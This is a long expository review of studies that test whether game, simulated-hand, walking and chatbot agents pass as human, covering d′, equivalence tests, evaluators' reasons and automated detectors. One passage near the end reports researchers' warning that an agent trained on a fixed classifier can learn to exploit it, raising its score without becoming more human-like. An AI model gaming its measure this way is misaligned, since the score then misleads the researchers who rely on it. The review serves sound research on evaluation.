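It is also unclear whether the agent passed as a person in real life or as a person playing a video game. Milani and colleagues asked which clip "navigates more like a human would in the real world", because they wanted a convincing character, not one that players would think a person was controlling. They later checked 53 of the evaluators' written explanations. In 11, the evaluator was clearly thinking of a person playing a video game, and in only 2 of a person in real life. The other 40 could have meant either.

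### A simulated hand beside a human-operated one

The 2025 study by Guo and colleagues tested macro action quantization (MAQ), which makes an agent build its behaviour from pieces of human movement. The researchers took 25 recordings of a person operating the simulated hand, set three aside, and cut the rest into overlapping segments of eight or nine actions. A neural network then compressed these segments into a "codebook" of 8 or 16 typical ones. A MAQ agent picks an entry from the codebook instead of the single action an ordinary agent would pick, and the network turns the entry into a short burst of movement that suits the hand's current position. The agent still learns by trial and error which choices earn reward, but all its choices resemble something a person did.

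Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three existing learning algorithms, known as IQL, SAC and RLPD. Each of 19 evaluators saw every agent once on each of the four tasks, beside a human clip. The agents fooled them in the following shares of trials:

| Algorithm | Without MAQ | With MAQ |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 24% | 39% |
| SAC | 19% | 34% |
| IQL | 13% | 32% |

A seventh agent, which simply imitated the recordings, fooled them 24% of the time.

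If evaluators either recognised the human or guessed with even odds, an error rate of 39% means they were guessing in 78% of trials.

The figure is also imprecise. If every evaluator answered every question, it corresponds to about 30 of 76 trials, with a 95% Wilson interval of 29% to 51%. That interval treats the answers as independent, although each evaluator gave four. A correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers would widen it to about 28% to 52%. The evidence that MAQ helps is stronger, because the rate rose by 15 to 19 points with all three algorithms.

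Luqman and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with a two-level codebook, in which the agent picks from a larger set of fine-grained movements and the program maps each one to a broader movement type. They showed 22 evaluators 24 pairs each, covering ten agents. If the trials were split evenly, with about 53 per agent, the best agent's rate of 43% has an interval of 31% to 57%. That rate applies only to the agent's better attempts.

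The seven older agents all scored within two points of their 2025 results. This is surprisingly close, since chance alone should typically move each score by 6 to 9 points between two studies of this size. Luqman and colleagues don't comment on the close match, but they acknowledge that a larger and more varied group of evaluators, with formal significance tests, would strengthen their findings.

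### How 39% can look like a near tie

The best agent looks much closer to human in Guo and colleagues' ranking test, which included the seven agents and the human. The human won 74% of their comparisons, and the best agent, RLPD with MAQ, won 71%. Guo and colleagues call these results comparable and conclude that the agent can convincingly fool people.

But a win rate doesn't account for the strength of the opponents, and most of these were weaker agents. Suppose that the human and the best agent each beat the other six agents 76% of the time, and that the human wins 61% of their direct meetings, as in the first test. If every pair meets equally often, the human's win rate is (61 + 6 × 76)/7 = 74% and the agent's is (39 + 6 × 76)/7 = 71%, which match the published figures. The 22-point gap in their direct meetings shrinks to 3 points because six of every seven comparisons for each are against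 the other agents.

The follow-up study shows how much an agent's win rate depends on its opponents. Luqman and colleagues ranked the human against six agents, all using either the original MAQ or the two-level version. RLPD with the original MAQ won 48% of its comparisons, down from 71% in the earlier study, presumably because it no longer had weak agents to beat. The human won 71% and the best agent 54%.

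### Putting detection on one scale

Percentages from different kinds of test aren't directly comparable. Comparing two clips is easier than judging a single clip, so evaluators will identify the same agent more often in a paired test. Signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out faint signals, provides a measure called d′ ("d-prime") that can be compared across these tests.

The theory assumes that each clip gives the evaluator an impression of how human-like it is, and that impressions of the same kind of clip vary along a bell curve. The measure d′ is the distance between the average human clip and the average agent clip, in standard deviations of that curve. In a paired test, the evaluator picks the clip that gives the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the share of correct answers is

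$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean. If an agent fools evaluators 39% of the time, they are right 61% of the time. On a bell curve, 61% lies below 0.28 standard deviations, and 0.28 × 1.41 gives a d′ of 0.4. An agent that fools them 19% of the time has a d′ of 1.2.

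| Agent | Evaluators picked the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, IQL (2025) | 87% | 1.6 |
| Game, hybrid (2021) | 84% | 1.4 |
| Hand, SAC (2025) | 81% | 1.2 |
| Game, symbolic (2021) | 77% | 1.0 |
| Hand, RLPD (2025) | 76% | 1.0 |
| Hand, RLPD with MAQ (2025) | 61% | 0.4 |
| Hand, RLPD with two-level codebook (2026) | 57% | 0.2 |

If evaluators saw one clip at a time and favoured neither answer, the formula would be $P = \Phi(d'/2)$. They would then be right about the SAC agent 73% of the time instead of 81%, even though the agent and their ability to tell it from a person had not changed.

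People usually do lean towards one answer. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked judges whether single pieces of conversation came from a human or a machine. The judges answered "human" for 66% of the human material and 53% of the machine material. Converting each percentage to a position on the bell curve and subtracting gives 0.41 − 0.08, a d′ of about 0.3. So the chatbots were roughly as hard to detect as the best hand agents. The 53% partly reflects the judges' readiness to say "human", so it isn't enough on its own to show that the chatbots passed.

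A d′ is as uncertain as the percentage it is calculated from. For the agent with 39%, the interval for d′ runs from about 0 to 0.8, or from undetectable to fairly easy to spot.

### Why finding no difference proves little

Milani and colleagues counted an agent as passing if the interval included 50%, a rule that makes passing easier in smaller studies. With only five answers, no agent can fail. Even if five evaluators judge one pair each and all pick the human, the exact interval, calculated earlier, starts at 48%, so the agent passes although it fooled nobody.

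The best MAQ agent also passes by this rule, since its interval of 29% to 51% includes 50%. With four times as many evaluators and the same 39% result, the interval would have been about 34% to 45%, and the same agent would have failed just because there were more evaluators.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researcher who claims that an agent passes. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest departure from 50% accuracy that would count as passing. With a margin of 10 points, the researcher has to show that evaluators are right more than 40% but less than 60% of the time. The lower limit is needed because evaluators who are consistently wrong can also tell the clips apart. If each limit is tested with a 5% risk of error, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

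To have an 80% chance of showing this for an agent that really is undetectable, a researcher needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 214$$

independent trials. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success, while 0.25 is the variance of a single answer when evaluators are right half the time. With 214 trials, the agent passes if evaluators pick the human between 98 and 116 times. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 856. An agent that is slightly detectable needs more trials as well: if evaluators are right 55% of the time, showing that they are within 10 points of 50% takes more than 600.

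Guo and colleagues' study had 76 trials, so only an exact 38–38 split would have passed, and an undetectable agent would produce that split just 9% of the time. The study could therefore show that an agent was detectable, but it had little chance of showing that one wasn't. The 552 answers about Milani and colleagues' agent would have been more than enough if they had been independent, but they concern only six pairs of clips. They can support a claim of equivalence for those six pairs, but they are much weaker evidence about other clips.

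Choosing the margin takes judgement. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d′ of 0.36, close to the best MAQ agent's, so a margin of 10 percentage points is fairly generous. It may be fine for a background character in a game but far too loose for a study of whether people can be deceived.

Careless evaluators who click at random push the result towards 50%, so carelessness can produce the effect that the researcher hopes to find, whereas in most experiments it hides it. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues also warn that judges who call everything human will be right exactly half the time. As a check, they included some trials with easy answers, and judges identified the machine in more than 75% of these. The plain IQL agent provides the same check in the hand study. Evaluators picked the human over it 87% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. Milani and colleagues gave each agent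 its own group of evaluators and screened out poor written answers, but none of their 92 evaluators saw an agent that was known to be easy to detect.

Researchers have also used much lower pass marks. In 1950 Turing predicted that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. That would mean fooling people at least 30% of the time. Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, recall that in 2014 the organisers of an event claimed a pass for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, after it convinced 33% of the judges. Whether the best MAQ agent passes depends entirely on the rule:

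| Rule | Result for 30 of 76 trials |
|---|---|
| The agent fools people at least 30% of the time | Pass |
| The 95% interval includes 50% | Pass, by about one point |
| The agent fools people at least 50% of the time | Fail |
| Accuracy is within 10 points of 50%, by an equivalence test | Fail |

### More human than people

An agent that fools evaluators 65% of the time has gone past the target. The evaluators can tell the clips apart as well as if they had picked the human 65% of the time, but they swap the labels. Their d′ is −0.5, and the agent fails an equivalence test.

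The 2012 BotPrize had a similar result. UT Austin reported humanness ratings of 52% for the two winning bots and 40% for the human players. If these ratings are the shares of "human" verdicts, d′ is about −0.3. A bot needed a rating of at least 50% to win the $7,000 prize. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) found the test challenging for the programs that entered the first contest, and as late as 2011 the best rating was 37.5%, according to New Atlas.

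The 50% threshold made less sense here than in a paired test. Players labelled each opponent separately, so the ratings depended on how readily they answered "human". A bot rated at 40% would have matched the human players exactly but missed the prize. The human players' rating is the better benchmark, and the winners exceeded it by 12 points.

The rating measures only what judges believe, so humans could have scored 100% only if judges never mistook a person for a bot. This answers Gizmodo's objection that humans should have scored 100% and that nothing can be more human than a human. *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (Taylor, 2012) reports that researchers attributed the result to the bots' designers, who had deliberately made them less than perfect.

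Chatbots have produced the same pattern. In recorded conversations that Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected, judges took the chatbot Blenderbot for a human 67% of the time when it was talking to another machine, but only 49% of the time when it was talking to a person. They recognised the people in conversations between two humans 64% of the time. Whether Blenderbot seemed more human than people therefore depended on the setting as much as on the program.

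The hand study contains a smaller example, in the pen-twirling task. Six evaluators ranked IQL with MAQ as the most human-like of the eight, five chose plain RLPD, and only two chose the human, about what random voting would give. These votes are too few to establish that the agents outdid the human, but they plausibly might have. Luqman and colleagues note that operating the hand remotely makes the human recordings somewhat jerky, so the human clip may not have matched the evaluators' idea of a hand twirling a pen.

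Whether overshooting matters depends on what the agent is for. Milani and colleagues distinguish characters that make a game world feel real from agents that test a game in place of its players. A character can be more convincing than a person without harm, but a tester that behaves the way people imagine players behave, rather than the way players actually do, will miss bugs that real players run into.

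### Robots, live judges and software detectors

Anyone can tell a physical robot from a person in a clip by its appearance, so *Towards Motion Turing Test* transfers the movements of both to the same digital body. Thirty people judged 1,000 sequences of movement by 11 models of humanoid robot and 10 people, in 15 categories of action. Researchers could test the walker in a similar way by recording people walking, replaying the movements on the walker's torso and legs, and showing these clips beside clips of the walker's own movement. Because the walker has no arms, the human clips would lose their arm swing, and a pass would apply only to the rest of the body.

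Another solution is to have a person and a program control the same robot. Zhang, Etesam and Lim propose a test in which a judge interacts with a robot for one minute, without speech, and then decides whether a person was operating it. *AI or Human?* (2025) describes a spoken version, with a robot that can move around, recognise people and handle objects. In both tests, as in the hand study, the agent has to pass for a person operating a machine, which is easier than passing for a person whose body the judge can see.

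Live tests also let the judge ask questions. In one by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and identified both correctly every time. Judges of the recorded conversations were right only 57% of the time on average. The questioning doesn't explain the whole difference, since the model sometimes identified itself as an AI and its response times may have revealed that it was one. When the researchers switched to a Llama model without safeguards, the 28 judges made some mistakes, but fewer as the conversations got longer.

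Milani and colleagues point out that live judging can be unreliable, because judges who take part in a game have to divide their attention between playing and judging. A team could combine live probing with recorded clips by having one person disturb both the agent and a human player in the same ways, then showing evaluators the recordings.

Some recent tests replace the human judge with software. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) examines whether agents that operate a phone can avoid detection by a program that analyses touches and sensor data. *I-Robot* presents a detector trained on the movements of people and 38 kinds of humanoid robot. The detector is meant to catch robots in human clothing, which someone could use to fake an alibi on surveillance footage. An agent that fools every human evaluator may still fail these tests, because software can detect patterns that people miss. In Zhang,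 Pavarino and colleagues' image-captioning task, judges recognised 46% of the machine-written captions, while a simple classifier without access to the images recognised 83%.

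## What do evaluators respond to, and do automatic measures agree with them?

Software can be better than people at detecting a machine because it can use evidence that people never notice, so comparing the two has to start with what people look for. After each pair of clips, Milani and colleagues asked their evaluators to explain in writing why one character seemed to move more like a person. Two of the researchers then sorted the explanations into categories.

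They took their first list of categories from earlier work. Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, had studied hundreds of judgements of an agent that evaluators couldn't reliably tell from a human player. The two coders tried the list on 53 explanations, working separately, then compared results and revised it. Six categories remained:

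| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | Whether the character or camera moves steadily or jerkily |
| Goal-directedness | Whether the character seems to know where it is going |
| Collision avoidance | Whether it steers clear of walls and objects |
| Receptivity to the environment | Whether it keeps to paths, picks up useful items and follows conventions |
| Intuition | A feeling that the evaluator can't explain |
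| Self-reference | A comparison with how the evaluator plays or moves |

For each mention, the coders also noted the direction (more smooth or less smooth, for example) and whether it described the clip that the evaluator had chosen as human-like or the other one. They coded three random explanations from each evaluator who had watched either the older hybrid agent or the new agent that passed the test. After they dropped the ambiguous explanations, 395 of 426 were left. Both coders worked on 99 of these, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

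Evaluators cited smoothness most often. It made up about 40% of their reasons for calling a clip human-like and about 49% of their reasons for calling one less human-like. They also often cited receptivity to the environment and goal-directedness.

These shares depend partly on the coding rules. When a remark fitted two categories, the coders used the narrower one, so "runs into a box" counted as a collision rather than aimless movement. Their guide also describes a seventh category, for remarks that a movement was too perfect or that a mistake looked human, but the published results omit it. Under the guide, any remark about smoothness counts as smoothness, even if the evaluator was describing a typical bot. The smoothness figures therefore probably include some remarks that movement looked too perfect to be human.

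Evaluators of the simulated hand gave more specific reasons, mostly about grip and force. The agent that opened the door with the back of its hand nearly always succeeded, but one evaluator thought its hand was "glitching" through the handle. Another praised the stable grip of the version trained with macro action quantization (MAQ). In the hammer task, the plain RLPD agent drove the nail in with one forceful blow and never failed. Guo and colleagues report that evaluators consistently found this unlike a human and preferred the MAQ version, which struck several times and succeeded in only 56% of attempts. One evaluator explained that a person aims with a light first blow and then hits harder.

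### Cues that people read in opposite ways

Milani and colleagues divided their evaluators into those who identified the human in more than 80% of pairs (at least five of six) and everyone else. Both groups mentioned smoothness equally often, but the accurate group more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person, and the less accurate group as a sign of a machine. The researchers suggest that the less accurate group expected an AI to move more perfectly than a human.

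The two groups may instead have described different behaviour, rather than held different beliefs, because they had mostly watched different agents. At least half of the hybrid agent's evaluators got five or six pairs right, compared with at most about a quarter of the new agent's. Milani and colleagues found no difference between the two agents in the mix of reasons, which counts against this explanation, but they don't publish the breakdown.

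Collisions are just as ambiguous. Most evaluators who mentioned them probably meant them as a fault, but one wrote that distracted humans bump into walls and readjust. Measurements from another game support this evaluator. Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, recorded two people and two programs collecting tokens in the same 40 mazes. The people hit 0.75 and 0.46 walls per section of maze. An agent trained by reinforcement learning hit 0.81, and a program that followed a stored map of walkable surfaces hit 0.16. An evaluator who took few collisions as a sign of a human player would have rated that program as more human-like than either person.

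Evaluators in the hand studies disagreed about corrections. Some of Guo and colleagues' evaluators liked an agent that aimed again after its first hammer blow. In the follow-up study, the evaluator who rejected a real human clip did so because the hand overshot and corrected itself.

How evaluators interpret a cue may also depend on their instructions. Milani and colleagues told evaluators to assume that the human player was competent and knew the map. This made wandering look machine-like, whereas an evaluator who imagined a beginner might have thought it looked human.

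Evaluators gave about the same mix of reasons for the agent that passed as for the one that failed. They seem to have come to the test with fixed expectations. Looking for the jerkier character, for example, helps identify the agent only if the agent is jerkier than the person.

### Do the reasons explain the choices?

People write their reasons after choosing, so they may be justifying a choice they made on other grounds. The hand comments are particularly limited. At the end of the ranking test, Guo and colleagues showed each evaluator the clips that person had ranked as most and least human-like and invited comments. The comments therefore concern only the extremes and come only from people who chose to write something, so we can learn little from them about close decisions.

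People won't mention a cue in their explanations if they use it without noticing. In Milani and colleagues' study, the symbolic agent's clips averaged 8.3 seconds and the hybrid agent's averaged 15.3 seconds. The researchers suspect the shorter clips made evaluators less certain, but none of the six categories covers clip length.

Changing an agent's behaviour gives better evidence of what evaluators respond to than asking them. Milani and colleagues added penalties and finer turns to the hybrid agent at the same time, which made it much harder to tell from a person. At least one of these changes must have affected evaluators' choices, but the result doesn't show which.

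A researcher could test each cue separately by editing recordings. For the walker, a script could filter out the shaking while leaving speed and stride length unchanged, and evaluators could compare the two versions. If they chose the edited clip no more often than the original, shaking wouldn't explain their judgements, even if they often mentioned it.

### How far do people agree?

Excluding "equal" answers, Dong and colleagues' three annotators agreed unanimously about the walker's human-likeness for 86% of pairs and about its speed for 99%. These rates are lower than the rates of agreement between two judges, which are more commonly reported. When three people choose between two clips and aren't unanimous, one of the three possible pairs of people still agrees. Two annotators therefore agreed, on average, 86 + 14/3 = 91% of the time about human-likeness and more than 99% of the time about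 speed. An automatic judge of human-likeness that matched individual annotators 91% of the time would agree with them as often as another annotator does.

People agree less about which agent is better than about which clip shows a human. In the 2021 game study by Devlin and colleagues, evaluators' scores on the six human-agent pairs had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in both groups. Luck alone would produce 15 to 17 points if everyone were equally skilled, so there is no sign that some evaluators were better than others. On the four pairs of agents, how often each evaluator preferred the hybrid agent varied more, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points in the two groups, compared with about 21 and 24 from luck alone. The extra variation suggests that people's tastes differ when neither clip is human.

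Evaluators disagreed more in the hand study. In the hammer task, the human's clip came first most often, but only five of the 19 evaluators ranked it first. The result was similar for moving the ball, where the human came first six times and IQL with MAQ five times. Part of this disagreement must come from the tournament, because each evaluator saw only some of the possible match-ups.

Familiarity with games made little measurable difference to evaluators' accuracy. Milani and colleagues used regression to predict each person's accuracy from their experience of action games in general and of the game in the study. Accuracy rose by 3, 4 or 6 points, depending on the agent, for each step up the scale of general experience, and fell slightly with experience of the particular game. None of these effects was statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to everyone knowing what walking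 and running look like. They expect experience to matter more in a full game with combat and tactics.

They conclude that there is no relationship, but the data don't support so strong a claim. On a four-answer scale like the 2021 study's, an effect of 6 percentage points per step would put regular players 18 points ahead of people who had never heard of such games. That is about one more correct pair out of six, and a study with 50 evaluators could easily miss it.

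### A classifier that separates humans from agents

Collecting human judgements for every new version of an agent is slow, so Devlin and colleagues built an automated Navigation Turing Test, a neural network classifier that estimates the probability that a human produced a recording. They trained it on 100 recordings of four human players and 198 recordings of agents, each labelled with its true source, without using evaluators' opinions. They wanted to see whether a classifier trained to recognise humans would also agree with people about what looks human.

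They tried four kinds of input:

- The character's position in three dimensions at each step.
- The video frames.
- A picture of the whole path from above.
- A "bar code", made by averaging each video frame into a single line of colour and stacking the lines into one image.

For positions and video frames, they compared a network that handles each moment separately with a recurrent one, which keeps track of the order. They trained each of the six resulting designs five times and tested it on the pairs evaluators had judged, which came from different players and a different stage of the agents' training.

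| Input and network | Human-agent pairs: matches majority | Human-agent pairs: rank correlation | Agent-agent pairs: matches majority | Agent-agent pairs: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, separately | 85% | 0.36 | 47.5% | −0.24 |
| Positions, in order | 85% | 0.17 | 40% | −0.25 |
| Video frames, separately | 63% | −0.04 | 22.5% | −0.17 |
| Video frames, in order | 77% | 0.22 | 42.5% | −0.06 |
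| Path from above | 58% | 0.22 | 52.5% | −0.09 |
| Bar code | 72% | −0.01 | 47.5% | −0.10 |

The classifier's 85% agreement with people doesn't show that it had learned how people judge. The majority of evaluators identified the human in every pair, so matching the majority was the same as identifying the human. A detector that relied on a detail people can't see would have scored just as well.

The pairs of agents are the most important test, because neither clip is human and only people's opinions can settle which is more human-like. No design did much better than chance on these pairs. This is unsurprising, because the training labels put both agents in the same class, so the networks weren't trained to tell which was closer to human. The walker's three clips also come from a single agent, so a classifier trained this way might be no use for ranking them.

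The rank correlations test whether the classifier is most confident about the pairs on which evaluators most agree. With only 12 human-agent pairs and eight agent-agent pairs, they are too imprecise to settle the question. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 for the human-agent pairs and 0.74 for the agent-agent pairs, and none comes close.

The most accurate networks received only positions, although evaluators watched video. Devlin and colleagues suspect that the networks given video overfitted, learning accidental details of the training clips. The best networks couldn't have used the camera movements that people often mention, so they matched the evaluators' answers using different evidence.

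### Comparing collections of movements

Colbert and Saeedi took a different approach, comparing the agent's typical movements with people's without training a classifier. They adapted a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "human" and "agent" to find out how large a difference chance would produce. The version they started from nearly always returned a p-value of 0, which is no help in ranking agents, so they replaced the shuffling with repeated random sampling. Their method works as follows:

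1. Cut every recording into short stretches of movement, between 4 and 32 steps long, and shift each one to begin at the same point.
2. Draw a random set of human stretches and a random set of agent stretches, and measure the distance between the two sets. Repeat this 1,000 times and note a low value, such as the one that only 10% of the distances fall below.
3. Mix all the stretches together, draw two sets from the mixture, and measure the distance between them. Repeat this 1,000 times too.
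4. Report the share of distances from step 3 that exceed the value from step 2.

If the agent moves as people do, mixing the stretches changes nothing, and about 90% of the distances exceed the value. If it moves very differently, the unmixed sets are much further apart than the mixed ones, and the share approaches 0%. Colbert and Saeedi call this share a p-value, but unlike an ordinary p-value, it isn't equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when there is no difference. The share also depends on the cut-off and the size of the random sets, so it can rank agents tested with the same settings but has no fixed pass mark.

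On the recordings from the 2021 game study, with stretches of four steps, the hybrid agent scored 19.6% and the symbolic agent 8.6%. The hybrid agent scored higher in all 12 combinations of settings. Colbert and Saeedi point out that this matches the evaluators' judgments, since they usually preferred the hybrid agent when they saw the two side by side.

With only two agents, though, a measure that ranked them at random would match people's ranking half the time. The 12 combinations all use the same recordings, so they aren't 12 independent successes. Evaluators also picked out the human slightly more often beside the hybrid agent than beside the symbolic one, which would suggest the opposite order.

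In the maze game, the two human players scored 70.1% when compared with each other, while the reinforcement learning agent scored 74.2% when compared with both players' combined recordings. The agent scored higher in seven of 12 settings, but it can do so without being especially human-like. If one player takes wide turns and the other tight ones, an agent that takes medium turns can be closer to their combined recordings than they are to each other.

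### Distance from human recordings

The hand studies used two kinds of distance between an agent's trajectories and recordings of people. Dynamic time warping matches up two sequences by stretching or compressing them in time, then adds up the remaining differences. The sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 have a distance of zero because the second only pauses longer at the start. The Wasserstein distance ignores order and measures how much one collection of values would have to change to become the other, so a recording played backwards has a distance of zero from the original because it contains the same positions.

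Guo and colleagues converted each distance to a similarity score on which a random agent gets 0 and human recordings compared with one another get 1. The follow-up study by Luqman and colleagues used the same scale, so its scores can be set beside the share of trials in which each agent fooled evaluators. The scores below come from dynamic time warping on the state of the hand and the object, averaged over four tasks:

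| Agent | Similarity score | Fooled evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, two-level codebook | 0.67 | 38% |
| IQL, MAQ | 0.64 | 32% |
| SAC, two-level codebook | 0.63 | 34% |
| RLPD, two-level codebook | 0.62 | 43% |
| SAC, MAQ | 0.56 | 33% |
| RLPD, MAQ | 0.56 | 37% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 13% |
| Imitation | 0.16 | 24% |
| RLPD | 0.11 | 25% |
| SAC | −0.50 | 18% |

Over all ten agents, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71. Nearly all of this comes from the gap between the six agents that build their behaviour from human movements and the four that don't. Among the top six alone, the correlation is 0.03.

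That disagreement may not reflect a flaw in the similarity score, because the evaluators' ranking of these agents could be mostly luck, which even a perfect measure wouldn't match. With about 53 trials per agent, chance alone would typically move each of the six percentages by 6 or 7 points, and their standard deviation is only 4. The two columns agree better when the learning algorithm stays the same. The two-level version beats MAQ on both measures for all three algorithms, although the evaluators' results for SAC differ by only one point.

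The plain IQL agent is a clearer case of disagreement. It has the highest similarity score of the bottom four, but it fooled the fewest people in both studies. Luqman and colleagues report that IQL agents touched objects with a precision and force that felt mechanical. A brief contact is a small part of a trajectory, so it barely changes an average distance, but it may decide an evaluator's answer. In Guo and colleagues' ranking test, where people mostly compared agents with one another, plain IQL did as well as plain RLPD and far better than SAC. Across the seven agents, the results of that test have a rank correlation of 0.85 with the similarity score, so the agreement also depends on which question people answer.

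The score can also miss failures that anyone would notice. In the hammer task, IQL with MAQ never drove in the nail but scored 0.64, only slightly less than the two-level version, which usually drove it in and scored 0.68.

The top of the scale is misleading too. For each task, Guo and colleagues set aside three human recordings and measured everything against them. They also published the raw distance between those three and the other 22 human recordings. Converted to the same scale, these distances give the 22 recordings scores of about 0.80 for the door, 0.51 for the hammer, 0.48 for the pen and 0.70 for the ball, an average of 0.62. The scores are probably below 1 because the 1 on the scale comes from comparing the three recordings with themselves as well as with one another, and each recording's distance from itself is zero.

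Several agents are already as human-like as people by this measure, but evaluators still picked out the human in 62% of trials against the highest-scoring agent. Closeness to a few recordings is therefore not enough to show that an agent looks human, and Guo and colleagues caution that their score doesn't capture everything about human-like behaviour.

### Using a measure alongside a small panel

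Even an imperfect measure can make a small panel's results more precise, provided that people judge a random sample of the clips it scores. Suppose evaluators rate 10 clips of the walker at one requested level, and a program scores those 10 and 490 others. The adjusted average rating is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_{10} + b\,(\bar{f}_{500} - \bar{f}_{10})$$

where $\bar{y}_{10}$ is the evaluators' average rating, $\bar{f}_{10}$ and $\bar{f}_{500}$ are the program's average scores for the 10 clips and for all 500, and $b$ is the rise in rating that goes with one extra point of score, estimated from earlier data. If the evaluators' average is 4.2, the program's averages are 0.6 for the 10 clips and 0.5 for all 500, and $b$ is 3, the adjusted rating is 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9. The 10 clips were a slightly lucky draw, and the formula corrects for it.

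The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between scores and ratings across clips at the same level. With a very large number of scored clips and a suitable $b$, the 10 rated clips are worth about $10/(1 - r^2)$ rated clips. That is about 28 clips for a correlation of 0.8, but only 11 or 12 for 0.36. A program whose scores don't correlate with the ratings adds almost nothing, but it doesn't bias the result, because the result is still based on the evaluators' ratings.

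This method makes up for a shortage of clips but not of evaluators. If all five evaluators believe that smooth movement indicates a person, the adjusted figure will reflect that belief more precisely.

A model trained on the panel's answers can hide the panel's reliance on a single cue. If the panel always marks the robot that fell as the least human-like, the model will learn to penalise falls, and its close agreement with the panel on new clips will show only that it learned the same rule. Researchers can detect this by recruiting different people and choosing clips that separate the suspected cue from the rest of the movement, such as a natural walk that ends in a fall paired with a stiff shuffle that doesn't.

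Other measures have different built-in errors. A classifier trained on the true source of each clip won't reproduce the panel's mistakes, but it may rely on differences that no viewer can see. A score based on distance from human recordings depends on which people the researchers recorded and how. For instance, the jerkiness of the remotely operated human hand becomes part of the standard for judging the simulated one.

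A vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images or video, could take the same test as the evaluators. Researchers should check it on pairs of agents as well as human-agent pairs, and swap the order of the clips to see whether its answers change. A model that receives only a few frames per second will miss much of the jerkiness that people mention most. The model may also have learned common stereotypes about robots from its training data, and it would then share the panel's errors even without being trained on the panel's answers.

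An automatic measure that agrees with human judgements may stop agreeing once an agent is trained to score well on it. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifier as a reward because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier, raising its score without looking more human. Researchers who train on a measure need new human judgements of the finished agent, because the measure was compared with judgements of behaviour that the agent no longer shows.

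## Does a correct ranking show that the agent follows the request?

A match between the evaluators' answers and the requested levels doesn't by itself show that the agent follows the request well, though Yuan and colleagues write of their blind evaluation that such a match "means that the agents can follow the humanness indicator well". If 100 people sorted 100 sets of clips perfectly, that would rule out guessing and lucky recordings, so the request must change something that people can see. But that could be something other than human-likeness, such as speed, or the change could be much smaller or larger than the user asked for.

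### Order, spacing and the top of the scale

A ranking records only the order of the clips. Imagine a walker that people would rate 2.0, 2.3 and 6.0 out of 7 at levels 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and another that they would rate 2.0, 4.2 and 6.0. Evaluators who can detect small differences would rank both sets of clips the same way, but a user who raised the level from 0.1 to 0.6 would find the first walker hardly any more human-like.

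Dong and colleagues found this kind of failure when they tested speed, which they could measure. They changed the requested speed three times during an 800-step run and compared the walker's actual speed with the speed that each requested level corresponded to in the recordings. AlignDiff stayed close to the target. The other three agents sped up and slowed down at roughly the right times but missed the target speeds. People who sorted clips from such an agent by speed could still have put them in the right order.

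Results for the one-legged hopper suggest that sorting can even get easier as the agent gets less precise. Dong and colleagues trained one AlignDiff hopper on a script's labels and another on people's labels. The script-trained hopper came closer to the requested levels, with a strength-model score of 0.628 against 0.485 (higher is better), yet people sorted its clips correctly less often, 85% of the time against 95%. The two strength-model scores probably come from different models, so they may not be strictly comparable. But an agent that exaggerates the difference between low and high levels will be easy to sort and will also miss its targets.

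Researchers could use the Bradley-Terry model to test whether the levels are correctly spaced. The 0-to-1 scale is a rescaling of the model's scores, so equal steps in level should be equally easy to see. In the earlier example, where scores ran from −3 to 2, a step of 0.2 equals one point of score. If the agent matches the requested level exactly, and evaluators are as consistent as the annotators were, they should prefer the higher-level clip 73% of the time, whether the two levels are 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.8 and 1. If they prefer it 55% of the time at the bottom of the scale and 95% at the top, the levels are in the right order but incorrectly spaced.

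A ranking also can't show that the top clip looks human, because level 1 is only the top of the recorded range. For Dong and colleagues' walker, level 1 is the most human-like movement that any of 32 trained policies produced.

### Steadiness, speed and posture

Both projects told annotators to choose the weaker option for human-likeness when the robot fell, shook or stood unsteadily. An annotator who follows this rule will prefer a stiff shuffle that stays upright to a natural walk that ends in a stumble. The strength model may then learn mostly about steadiness, in which case the agent will become steadier when a user asks it to be more human-like.

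There is some evidence that annotators went beyond the rule about falling and shaking. Dong and colleagues trained strength models on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 comparisons and tested them on 800 others. Accuracy for human-likeness rose from 79% to 84% to 88%, while accuracy for stride length stayed at about 83%, although its definition contains the same rule. If annotators had judged human-likeness mainly by an obvious fault such as a fall, 800 comparisons would probably have been enough for a model to learn it. But the evidence is weak, because a network may also need many examples to recognise shaking.

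Ranking behaviours by speed or posture could produce the same order as ranking them by human-likeness. Dong and colleagues trained their 32 policies with randomly chosen target speeds and torso heights, so any differences in human-likeness arose as a by-product. At the lowest torso height the walker moves almost on its knees, which few people would call human-like, so the agent could satisfy many requests for human-likeness just by standing taller. Sorting the paper's example clips for human-likeness (a run, a limp and tiny steps) by speed would also give the correct order.

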